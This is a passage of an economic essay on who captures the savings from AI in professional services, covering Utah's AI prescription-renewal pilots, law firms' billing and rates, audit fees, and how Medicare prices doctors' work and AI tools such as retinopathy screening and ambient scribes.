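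The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic program in an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances often change within six months, and that the drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association said that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes." *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) also quotes Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills to license AI medical services, who attributed the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears.

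Both arguments have some support. Utah removed several drugs from the list after doctors objected, including one for irregular heartbeats, so the doctors' concerns had some basis. But a doctor who renews a prescription without seeing the patient would miss the ulcer too, and patients who cannot get an appointment may go without the drug. Doctors who charge for renewal visits also have income at stake, while Cicero's founder, Joe Lonsdale, made his name by co-founding a software company that sells AI.

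According to Stephen and Love, the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can help clients who cannot judge quality, but that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Utah has something like the opposite problem, because the five people who oversee the Doctronic program are AI specialists and none is a doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state was mostly taking the company's word. Since the medical board's letter, the board and the AI office have formed a joint working group.

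Utah added three pilots in October, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne program is the first in which AI writes new prescriptions as well as renewing old ones. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the program starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review.

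Patients therefore pay very little even though doctors are still involved. At $150 an hour, $4 buys 96 seconds of a doctor's time and leaves nothing for the software. Either the reviews are very quick or Doctronic is losing money on them, and in both cases the price is a poor guide to what renewals will cost after the trial.

### New bills and new limits

Utah is unusual because it suspended its rules for particular companies. Efforts to change the law for everyone have moved more slowly. A bill in Congress, described in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Perrone reported in July 2026 that federal and state laws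 still limited prescribing to licensed professionals and that the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbot. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on Cicero's template.

State legislatures have been both tightening and loosening these rules. According to Tanner, Manatt Health counted more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 of them had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

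Some of the new laws bar AI from posing as a professional. California's AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, forbids developers to use words or design features that suggest a licensed person is providing the care. Chen and colleagues note that it also lets the state's licensing boards investigate and penalize violations. A chatbot in California can still tell patients what their symptoms might mean, so the law leaves them an alternative to the doctor.

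Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025, when it banned companies from using AI to provide therapy and allowed therapists to use it mainly for administrative work. The ban removes a risk to patients, but also a cheaper alternative to seeing a therapist. The professions' argument that licensing rules protect consumers is therefore stronger for rules like California's. For rules like Illinois's, the argument depends on how AI compares with the care people would otherwise get, and many people who need therapy would get no care at all.

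The case for protection is also stronger for people who hire a lawyer once than for companies, which can judge legal work better and, as Stephen and Love point out, take their future business elsewhere. Reserving work for licensed professionals therefore most helps the people least able to afford the fees it supports.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong

Clients also pay professionals to take responsibility for their advice. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief that cites nonexistent cases is as responsible for it as if a junior lawyer had written it, and a doctor who approves a harmful prescription renewal can face a malpractice claim. Developers of general-purpose chatbots try to avoid that kind of liability. In the April 2025 version of its model guidelines, which Chen and colleagues cite, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal harm as an aim and instructed its models to give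 medical information but not definitive advice.

Companies have a harder time avoiding responsibility for advice that they sell or give under their own name. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Utah's agreements to suspend rules for AI companies can include fines and compensation for users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

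The value of a human signature depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If a serious mistake leads to an average claim of $100,000 and the AI makes one in every 10,000 renewals, the liability costs whoever carries it $10 per renewal, more than twice what Doctronic charges. A doctor who catches half of those mistakes saves $5 per renewal, which pays for two minutes of their time at $150 an hour. If the AI makes one serious mistake in 100,000 renewals, the liability costs $1 and the doctor's check is worth 50 cents, or 12 seconds of their time. Many injured patients never sue, so the actual liability would cost less.

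A professional's signature stays valuable for longer when the stakes are higher. If a flaw in a large merger contract could cost $5 million, and one contract in 10,000 has such a flaw, the expected liability is $500 per contract. That is small next to the fees on such a deal, and an AI vendor with a good record could insure against it as easily as a law firm could. On these numbers, liability explains why clients want someone accountable, but it does not justify a high fee once mistakes are rare.

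Most vendors have not offered such guarantees, and the law is unclear about who would be at fault. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to Utah's trials because human review would become occasional. If doctors check one renewal in ten, a patient harmed by one of the other nine would have to make a claim against the company. Under ordinary malpractice rules, the patient would also have to prove that someone was careless, which is difficult when the system made the error while working as designed.

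Lovén suggests a new kind of credential whose holders would be strictly liable for any AI output they signed, paying for mistakes even if they had not been careless. Clients would then know that a signature had value even if the signer had spent only 12 seconds on it. Competition among signers could also push the fee toward the expected cost of the mistakes, if regulators did not limit how many people could hold the credential.

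## Do savings reach the client in law and auditing?

Few companies can replace their law firm or auditor with software, so most will save money from AI only if the fees they pay fall. American law firms have been charging more instead. As Zhang and colleagues noted, the largest firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 on nearly flat hours. Citi, which has a business serving law firms, surveyed more than 200 of them and also found that rates grew faster than hours. In the first nine months of 2025, their rates grew 9.6% and their hours 1.9%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025).

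### Rates and profits in 2026

Thomson Reuters, which sells research and AI tools to lawyers, publishes a quarterly index of law firms' finances. It measures price mainly by the worked rate, the hourly rate a client agrees to after negotiating a discount. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, worked rates were 7.0% higher than a year earlier and hours were up 2.7%. The table adds growth in hours by firm size from Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q1 2026 LFFI analysis* (2026).

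| US law firms | Rise in worked rates | Growth in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 largest by revenue | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Next 100 | About 7% | 3.9% |
| Midsize | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The largest firms raised their rates by more than 12%. Midsize firms raised theirs more slowly than in 2025, the first slowdown in any of the three groups since 2021.

Worked rates rose 7.1% in the second quarter (Arvizu, *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, 2026), and hours were growing fast enough to make 2026 the busiest year since 2021 (Thomson Reuters Institute, *Q2 2026 LFFI*, 2026). In January, by contrast, Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) had described many companies' top lawyers as planning large spending cuts, with forecasts pointing to a contraction by the middle of the year.

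Wells Fargo, another bank with a legal business, surveyed the 200 largest firms and found that their revenue rose 12.4% and their net income 17.5% in the first half of 2026 (Rubino, 2026, *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half*). At those rates, a firm that started with $100 million in revenue and $40 million in profit would collect $12.4 million more from clients, of which $7 million would go to the partners and $5.4 million to higher costs. Profit per equity partner rose almost as fast as total profit because firms promoted few people to equity partner.

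These figures fit the view that owners are gaining, but they do not show that the gains came from AI.

### Why rates went up

The increases started too early for generative AI to have caused them. Thomson Reuters Institute dates the upward trend in rates to 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. By 2025, profit per lawyer at the 100 largest firms was almost 54% higher than in 2019, according to ABA Journal's *Law firms saw surge in demand and profits in 2025* (2026). AI may have kept the trend going, but at least four other factors could also have done so or could make the increases look larger than they are.

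Part of the increase is in list rates that large clients don't pay. If a firm raises its list rate from $1,000 to $1,100 and a client's negotiated rate goes from $900 to $963, the list rate rises 10% but the client pays only 7% more, because its discount has grown from 10% to 12.5%. Thomson Reuters Institute found this pattern at the 200 largest firms. But the 7% increases in its index are already net of these discounts, so list rates explain only the largest increases reported in headlines.

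Even the agreed rate can overstate what firms collect. In the Wells Fargo survey, list rates rose by more than 10%, but realized rates rose by only 7.3%, compared with 9% a year earlier. Most of the gap came from work that firms had not yet billed or clients had not yet paid for. This unbilled and unpaid work grew 17.7%, and firms waited 8.5 days longer for payment. If clients are delaying payment to dispute the hours, some of the savings from AI may eventually reach them as write-offs.

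The client-mix effect could also explain part of the increase, because clients have been moving work to cheaper firms. Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2025 LFFI* describes large companies doing this in 2025. But the shift in any one year is small. Suppose one of the largest firms sells half its hours at $1,000 and half at $500, and its hours grow 1.2% while the market's grow 2.7%. If all the growth it missed was in the cheaper work, its average rate rises by only 0.5%. With the price sensitivities from the earlier example, losing that much cheaper work would give the firm reason to raise its markup by about 1%.

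The mix of work may have changed more than total hours suggest. If the firm's $1,000-an-hour work grew 20% and its $500-an-hour work shrank 18%, its hours would rise about 1% but its average rate would rise 6%. The shift is only partly due to AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies were already splitting up their legal work and sending more of it to cheaper firms before generative AI.

Strong demand is a better explanation. Wells Fargo credits much of the growth to the AI investment boom, which has given law firms data center contracts to negotiate and companies to prepare for stock market listings. *Law Firms in Texas 'Off to a Very Strong Start'* (Curriden, 2026) reports, from Citi data, that corporate lawyers in Texas had their busiest half-year since 2021 and that fees rose by more than 10%. Law firms are therefore earning a good deal from AI-related legal work, whether or not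 they use AI themselves. Demand does not explain everything, though, because rates rose fastest at the 100 largest firms, where hours grew least, and the average lawyer in the index billed slightly fewer hours in the first quarter than a year earlier.

### Do higher rates mean higher bills?

Clients might also be paying more per hour because AI has made each hour more valuable. As in the earlier 100-hour example, a higher rate can still lead to a smaller bill. The indexes cannot show whether this is happening because they count total hours, not the hours spent on each matter.

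Other evidence gives little sign that savings reach clients. Rates have risen fastest at the firms with the highest revenue per lawyer, which report using AI less extensively than others. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent sign that hours fell faster after 2022 in the legal specialties where AI does best on tests. Hours in patent and tax work had already been falling for years.

Associates, whose research and drafting AI is supposed to speed up, billed 4.3% more hours in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Partners without a share of the profits billed 6.0% more, and equity partners billed 1.2% less. If AI was cutting the hours on each matter, the number or size of matters must have grown more than enough to offset the savings. Large law firms were still increasing their headcount, unlike other employers of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

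Associates' rates at the largest firms averaged $798 an hour in 2026, 33% more than in 2023, according to Persuit, a company whose software clients use to collect bids from law firms. At that rate, a client pays less for associates than in 2023 only if their hours on the matter have fallen by more than a quarter. Partners' rates rose 29%.

LexisNexis, which also sells legal AI, found a similar gap in its billing data. Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes* reports that the highest associate rates were approaching $2,500 an hour and rising faster than partners' rates. This is odd if AI is making associates' work less scarce. AI taking over the cheapest hours could raise the average rate, but it doesn't explain an increase in the highest rates.

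### KPMG's audit

KPMG got its auditor, Grant Thornton, to cut its fee by 14%, to $357,000, after citing AI. The accounts report the fee in dollars, but KPMG would have paid it in pounds. The pound was stronger on average in 2025 than in 2024, so the cut in pounds was probably somewhat larger than 14%.

KPMG argues differently when it is selling audits. Asked about the negotiation, it acknowledged that AI can make audits more efficient but stressed that the systems also cost money to build and run. It expected AI to affect audit quality most, The Irish Times reported. Both positions could be right, because an auditor who used to check 60 invoices by hand might now have software read all 100,000 for the same fee.

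If so, investors benefit from a more thorough audit, while the company pays the same fee. The company's managers may not value the extra scrutiny, and investors cannot easily tell whether they are getting it. This makes it hard to contradict an auditor who claims to have used the saving to improve quality.

KPMG's success is also a poor guide to what other companies can get, because its books are fairly simple and a smaller firm could audit them. Four firms, including KPMG, audit nearly all of the largest listed companies, and independence rules can disqualify a firm that also does consulting for the client. A multinational may therefore have only one or two realistic alternatives to its current auditor. This may partly explain why average audit fees kept rising across most of Europe while auditors were investing in AI.

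But audit clients can compare fees more easily than law firms' clients can, because listed companies generally publish their audit fees, while law firms negotiate privately with each client. A finance director who reads about KPMG's discount can ask for the same.

### What the banks asked for

Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have all pressed their law firms for a share of the savings from AI. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley was going further than the other two. According to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026), its general counsel, Eric Grossman, said the bank would put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding by the end of the year. It would pay for that work through fixed fees or similar arrangements.

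Other clients were also asking about savings from AI. A law firm partner who works on corporate restructurings told 9fin, a financial news service, that such questions were in "almost every pitch I see."

Grossman expected the bank to pay less but thought that law firms could stay as profitable by handling more matters. In the earlier example, where AI shortened a 100-hour job, a fixed fee of $47,000 would have saved the client $3,000 and raised the firm's margin by $1,000. But that firm had other work for the staff it freed. One firm can win such work from another, but banks will not do many more deals just because legal fees are lower. If all of a bank's firms become faster, some will end up with idle associates.

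Commentators quoted by eDiscovery Today compared the banks' demands to asking for a discount because lawyers had replaced typewriters with word processors. The comparison is weak because word processors mostly saved secretaries' time, which clients seldom paid for by the hour, whereas AI saves associates' time, which they do pay for.

The effect on fees was small at the time. Almost half of large law firms told Citi that AI had already affected how they price, but Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, saw no firm-wide move away from hourly billing. She expected firms to offer fixed fees for routine work and keep billing complex work by the hour, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). Both can be true, because a firm that had quoted a single fixed fee could say that AI had affected its pricing. Citigroup expected to have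 its new arrangements within about a year, so 2027 will be the first full year in which the banks' demands could affect what they pay.

### Billing rules and fixed fees

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) said that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend, including when they use AI. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the facts of a case may charge only for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking the draft, even if writing it without AI would have taken four hours. The ABA applied the same principle in 1993 to lawyers who reuse research they did for an earlier client. Its opinions are advisory, but the state authorities that discipline lawyers often follow them.

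Lawyers generally cannot charge clients for learning to use a tool they will use in many cases. They also cannot charge separately for software in their ordinary overheads unless the client agrees in advance. If a vendor charges for each use, the lawyer may pass on the actual cost but not add a markup.

These rules limit billable hours but leave the rate to negotiation. A lawyer who loses a tenth of their hours to AI and cannot replace them with other work can make up the loss by raising their rate 11%. Clients would struggle to tell this increase from the ones firms have been making since 2021. The rules are also hard to enforce, because only the lawyer knows how long the work took.

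Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps whatever AI saves unless the client bargains for a lower price. The ABA and Virginia's bar differ on whether a much quicker job must cost less. Under either view, a regulator would also consider the usual fee for such work and the result the lawyer achieved, so it is unlikely to object when a bank has agreed to the price.

Who gets the saving from AI therefore depends on how the two sides set the fixed fee. If they base it on last year's hourly bills, the saving goes to the firm. Bidding can pass the saving to the client, but only if at least two bidders use AI. Suppose three firms would each need $50,000 to take on a matter, or $46,000 with AI. If only one of them uses AI, it can win with a bid just under $50,000 and keep nearly all of the saving. If two of them do, they will bid each other down to about $46,000, and the client gets the saving.

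A fixed fee also changes how a firm might exploit a client who cannot judge the work. Instead of doing unnecessary work to bill more hours, the firm can increase its profit by doing too little, for example by not checking the AI's draft. A bank with its own lawyers can spot-check the work, but a smaller client may not learn of the omission until the contract is disputed in court.

### Smaller firms still bill by the hour

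Most clients of smaller firms have not been offered flat fees. The company 8am, which sells billing and payment software to lawyers, analyzed the invoices of more than 60,000 firms on its platforms, mostly in the US. Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* that flat fees made up 15% of invoices in the first half of 2026, down from 16% a year earlier. Almost 48% of firms billed entirely by the hour, and about 10% used only flat fees.

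The type of work largely determines how firms charge:

| Practice | Share of invoices with a flat fee |
|---|---|
| Traffic offenses | 87.7% |
| Immigration | 64% |
| Business and corporate | 10% |
| Civil litigation | 6.7% |
| Family law | 2.8% |

Only firms with six to ten employees raised their hourly rates, by 4.3%. But monthly billings rose by 5% to 8% across the four size groups, largely because firms billed for more of the time they recorded. Firms with 11 or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours than a year earlier but billed nearly 12% more hours, because the share of recorded hours they billed rose from 44% to 49%. Their clients therefore paid more even though rates and working hours hardly changed.

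These data don't show how much the firms used AI. 8am also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it advises firms to check how much of their time they invoice before raising rates, and its software helps them do that. Even so, the invoices are better evidence of what clients pay than opinion surveys are. In LexisNexis research, 94% of lawyers used AI for legal work and 55% expected it to change how firms bill, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

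Clio, another seller of software to law firms, reported in October 2026 that AI was raising billable hours, according to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026). Lawyers with AI may be taking on more cases, which would help people who could not find a lawyer before. They may also be doing more work on each case, which the client may or may not need.

### Taking the work in-house

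Large companies can also do the work themselves. Ford's general counsel, Steven Croley, said the carmaker was hiring more lawyers and using outside firms less where AI made it cheaper to do so. In Britain, Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption* that companies' own legal teams were doing more work with AI. Everlaw, which sells document-review software to companies as well as law firms, found that in-house teams were using AI to cut their use of outside lawyers.

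National employment data do not show such a shift. Zhang and colleagues calculated that 29.0% of privately employed American lawyers worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019, after a substantial rise during the 2010s. Within states, companies did not clearly speed up their hiring of lawyers after 2022, and industries that adopted more AI did not hire more of them. The data end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker than today's, and a legal department that uses AI may take on more work without hiring anyone.

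Companies may also gain from the option of doing the work themselves without using it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company brings a type of work in-house if it has more of it each year than

break-even volume = yearly fixed cost ÷ (outside price − in-house cost per job)

For example, a law firm might charge a company $1,000 to review a supply contract. The company could do the reviews itself for $400 each plus $300,000 a year for staff and systems, so it would need 500 contracts a year to break even. If it has 400, it uses the law firm and pays $400,000. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $200 per contract plus $240,000 a year, the company could review its 400 contracts for $320,000, and the law firm would have to lower its price to $800 to keep the work. The company would then save 20%, but because the work stays at the law firm, the saving would not appear in employment data.

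This saving depends on volume. A company with 50 contracts a year would still spend $250,000 to do them in-house, five times what it pays the law firm. It cannot credibly threaten to leave, so the law firm can keep charging it $1,000 per contract.

### Which clients have leverage

Large companies with a steady flow of routine work have the most leverage, because their in-house lawyers know how long the work should take and the companies can put it out to bid or do it themselves. They have less leverage on large deals. In a $5 billion takeover, a company might pay its lawyers $20 million, or 0.4% of the price, and few companies would risk the deal by changing firms to save a tenth of the fee. Grossman said Morgan Stanley would keep paying large sums for the best lawyers' judgment.

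Smaller companies won't automatically benefit from the discounts banks negotiate. When a seller charges everyone the same price, the risk of losing some customers keeps the price down for all of them. Law firms quote each client separately, so a firm that gives Citigroup a discount can still charge a local manufacturer the full rate. The manufacturer's best chance of saving is with midsize law firms, because their rates are lower and rising more slowly, and they tend to use AI more.

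Flat fees may work better for individuals than for an existing corporate client. Someone with a speeding ticket can call three lawyers, compare prices for much the same service and choose the cheapest. If AI cuts the lawyers' costs, competition should bring these fees down. Someone getting divorced usually pays by the hour and cannot compare total costs in advance, because nobody knows how long the case will take. Changing lawyers halfway also means paying the new one to read the file.

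People who sue over an injury typically pay their lawyer a share of the money they win, often a third. At that rate, a client who settles for $90,000 pays $30,000 whether the case took the lawyer 60 hours or 40. Because these clients pay nothing up front, they have little reason to shop around for a lower percentage, so AI can cut the lawyer's work substantially without changing what they pay.

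## Who gains in medicine, where insurers set prices?

American patients rarely bargain over a doctor's fee. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people 65 and older and some disabled people, publishes a price for nearly everything a doctor does, and many private insurers set their prices as a percentage of Medicare's. A doctor who gets faster therefore keeps the saving until those prices change.

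### How Medicare prices a doctor's work

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has used its present system for paying doctors since 1992. According to its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS assigns each service relative value units for the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance. The work units reflect how long the service takes and how demanding it is. CMS adjusts the total for local costs and multiplies it by a dollar amount, the conversion factor, which is $33.40 for most doctors in 2026.

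Suppose reading a complex scan is worth 2 units for the radiologist's work and 1 unit for everything else. Medicare pays $100.20, of which $66.80 is for the work. A radiologist who needs 20 minutes per scan earns $200 an hour from the work units. If AI cuts the reading time to 15 minutes, the radiologist earns $267 an hour, or about $100,000 more over a year of 1,500 hours, provided there are enough scans to read. If CMS then cuts the work units in proportion, to 1.5, the fee drops to $83.50 and the radiologist earns $200 an hour again.

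How much the radiologist gains therefore depends on how long CMS takes to notice. CMS has mostly relied on the RUC, a committee of doctors convened by the American Medical Association (AMA), which surveys doctors about how long their own services take. CMS now criticizes these surveys for low response rates and for estimates that disagree with other data. The doctors surveyed also have a stake in the result.

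Patients may not notice the fee change. Someone on Medicare usually owes 20% of the fee, so the revision in this example would save them $3.34, though many have a second policy that pays their share. A privately insured patient with a $30 copayment would still pay $30.

Medicare as a whole may not save either. According to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, the law requires CMS to offset changes in relative values that would move total spending by more than $20 million. If CMS lowers the value of scans, it has to raise the conversion factor, which shifts the money to other doctors.

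### What happened to the cataract fee

Cataract surgery replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Surgeons gradually switched to a technique that breaks up the old lens with ultrasound and removes it through a small cut, and an operation that could once take an hour now often takes less than 20 minutes. Medicare's fee to the surgeon fell over the same decades:

| Year | Medicare's fee for a routine cataract operation |
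|---|---|
| 1986 | About $1,925 |
| 1994 | About $952 |
| 1999 | $773 |
| 2018 | $656 |
| 2020 | $558 |
| 2025 | $522 |

The 1986 and 1999 figures come from Ophthalmology Management's *Going Broke on Cataracts*, and the 1994 figure from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. They may not cover exactly the same services as the later figures. But $1,925 in 1986 is more than $5,500 in 2025 money, so the fee has lost about 90% of its value. Even a surgeon who now operates four times as fast earns much less per hour of surgery than in 1986. Pass-through was well over 100%, which suggests that the old fee included a good deal of rent. A patient's 20% share fell from about $385 to $104.

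The fee for cataract surgery fell in steps, some of which were political decisions. In 1987 Congress cut Medicare's fees for 12 procedures it considered overpriced, including cataract surgery. Doctors could have tried to make up the loss by operating more, but *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987* (1993), a study in the American Journal of Public Health, found that growth in the volume of these procedures slowed substantially.

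Ophthalmology Management's *The 2020 Cataract Surgery Cuts* reports that before the 15% fee cut in 2020, the RUC had lowered its estimate of operating time by 10% and of follow-up visits from four to three. Parke, who headed the American Academy of Ophthalmology, wrote that most of the cut came from the lost visit, so faster surgery accounted for only a small part.

According to Walton, in *The Future of Reimbursement*, a much deeper cut of nearly 50% was under consideration until the surgeons' societies argued that the operation was unusually intense and complex. Parke noted that Medicare still valued the operation more per minute than bypass surgery or the removal of a brain tumor. A profession that helps to set its own prices can keep part of a productivity gain even after the insurer notices it.

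The 15% fee cut still reduced surgeons' profits. Walton, a surgeon, says overhead commonly takes 71% of an eye practice's revenue. At that rate, the old fee of $654 left a profit of $190. If overhead stays the same in dollars, the new fee leaves $93, about half as much.

### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Revising thousands of services one at a time is slow, so in 2026 CMS tried a general cut. It reduced both the work units and the time it assumes the doctor spends on the procedure itself by 2.5% for services that it does not price by time, such as operations, scans and diagnostic tests. Office visits and new procedure codes are exempt. CMS reasoned that practice and better technology make doctors faster at these services while the fees stay the same. It plans to repeat the cut every three years.

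Davis (2025) explains in *A Halloween “treat”* that CMS arrived at the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, which tracks the cost of running a practice. That adjustment reflects productivity in the US economy generally, not how much faster any doctor has become, so payment for a scan that AI reads in half the time is cut by the same percentage as payment for an operation that takes as long as before.

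For the scan in the earlier example, the adjustment cuts the $100.20 fee by $1.67. AI saved the radiologist a quarter of the time on each scan. If CMS used only this adjustment, it would take until the eleventh round, in 2056, to reclaim nearly all of that saving.

Doctors objected strongly to the efficiency adjustment. The AMA counted more than 7,000 affected services, 95% of those that physicians provide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment*. Childers and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million operations and found that operating times rose by about 3% between 2019 and 2023. If surgery is not getting faster, the adjustment cuts surgeons' pay for efficiency gains they have not made.

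Cutting payments for procedures also raises other doctors' pay, because CMS has to spend the savings on other services. Family doctors, who mostly bill for visits, gain at the expense of surgeons and radiologists. Patients and taxpayers get almost none of the money.

The 2027 rule, which CMS finalized on November 4, 2026, does not include a second efficiency cut. The next one is due in 2029. The conversion factor will fall by 2.31%, to $32.63. A practice that received $500,000 from Medicare in 2026 will lose about $11,600 as a result. The decrease is unrelated to AI. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of it to the end of a one-year 2.5% increase, which Congress could still replace. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) points out that doctors generally cannot make up the loss by charging Medicare patients more.

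CMS has continued to lower payment for individual services that have become quicker. The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026) describes one such service, an injection treatment for varicose veins. The RUC wanted to keep its value at 2.93 work units, but CMS proposed 2.62 because it saw no evidence that the work had become more intense. CMS is also reducing payment for overlapping work. When a doctor bills for a visit and a minor procedure on the same day, CMS says Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper one, rather than the 50% less it had proposed.

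### Paying extra for software in mammography

Medicare can also pay more when a doctor uses new technology. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to recheck. Congress soon required Medicare to pay extra when radiologists used it, and many private insurers also paid extra.

Radiologists used the software on fewer than 4% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% in 2008. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 extra per mammogram and private insurers often more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. These payments gave clinics a reason to buy the software whether or not it helped. At $10 a scan, a clinic that did 10,000 mammograms a year would collect $100,000.

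Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. After they did, the share of healthy women whom their radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 women. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80% to 84%, but the difference could easily have been chance.

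Lehman and colleagues (2015) answered two possible objections from supporters, that radiologists were still learning to use the software and that the clinics were using film rather than digital images. They compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it, all taken between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way and cleared healthy women equally often. The 107 radiologists in the study who had worked both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it. They may have trusted it too much and looked less carefully at areas it had not marked.

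In 2017, almost two decades after the approval, Medicare folded the extra payment into the ordinary mammogram fee. Until then, vendors and clinics had collected the money while many women had unnecessary biopsies. Neither patients nor insurers could tell from any single mammogram whether the software had helped, which made computer-aided mammography a credence good for both.

Today's AI reads mammograms much better, so these results are a poor guide to its accuracy. They are more useful as an example of what happens when an insurer pays for the use of a tool before anyone has measured its effect on patients.

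### What Medicare pays for an AI diagnosis

Medicare now has several payment codes for AI. The clearest case of a machine replacing a specialist's judgment is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reading them. A family doctor's assistant can take the photographs during a routine visit.

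Since 2021 this service has had its own billing code, for which Medicare has paid roughly $40 to $45. A full examination by an eye specialist costs Medicare about three times as much, but it also checks for glaucoma, cataracts and other problems. A closer comparison is a doctor's remote reading of the same photographs, for which Medicare pays about $30. Medicare therefore pays more for the automated service than for the doctor's reading it replaces, partly because the fee also covers the camera and the software.

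Several companies now sell such systems. Their competition lowers what clinics pay them, but it doesn't lower the price of a screening as it would in an ordinary market. If one vendor charges $25 per patient and a rival offers $10, a clinic that switches keeps the $15 difference, and Medicare still pays $45 until CMS revises the code.

Clinics have been slow to claim this money. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening from 2018 to mid-2023 in a large database of American insurance claims, although some 38 million Americans have diabetes. A small practice with few diabetic patients may never recover the cost of the camera.

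Other AI services cost far more. Medicare pays hospitals about $1,000 when software such as HeartFlow's uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through a patient's heart arteries. This can spare the patient an invasive test that costs several times as much, so Medicare may still save money. But CMS's formula works best for staff time, supplies and equipment, and has no good way to price software that costs a lot to develop and almost nothing for each additional use.

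Hospitals can also get temporary extra payments for new technology. Devices that the FDA designated as breakthroughs have been able to qualify without proof that they improve patients' health. The American College of Radiology reports that CMS will close this route for fiscal year 2028 applications, after which every applicant must show a substantial clinical improvement. If Medicare had applied that standard to computer-aided mammography, it would probably have avoided most of the expense.

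### Software that writes the notes

By 2025 the most popular AI tools among American doctors were "ambient scribes," which listen to a visit and draft the medical note. They save less time than their popularity suggests. Lukac and colleagues (2025) compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking in a randomized trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. One cut the time doctors spent on each note by almost 10%, and the other had no clear effect. Doctors in several studies also reported less burnout, which benefits them even if nobody's income changes.

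The financial gain also looks small. Holmgren and colleagues (2026) found that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted an AI scribe billed about 1.8 more relative value units and saw slightly less than one more patient a week than those who did not. At Medicare's rate, the extra units are worth about $60 a week, or $3,000 a year. A subscription costs from about $1,000 to several thousand dollars a year, so the vendor may collect most of the extra revenue.

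Scribes can also raise income without saving time. Medicare pays about $90 for an ordinary office visit and about $130 for the next level up, and the level depends largely on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. A fuller note can support billing at the higher level. If a doctor has 3,000 visits a year and 5% of them move up one level, the practice collects about $6,000 more for the same care.

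This may be overcharging, or doctors may previously have billed too little because they had no time to write everything down, and an insurer cannot easily tell which. Riverside Health, a hospital system in Virginia, reported that after it introduced a scribe, its doctors' work units rose 11% and they recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that affect Medicare's payments to private plans. But there was no comparison group, and the figures do not show whether patients' conditions had previously gone unrecorded.

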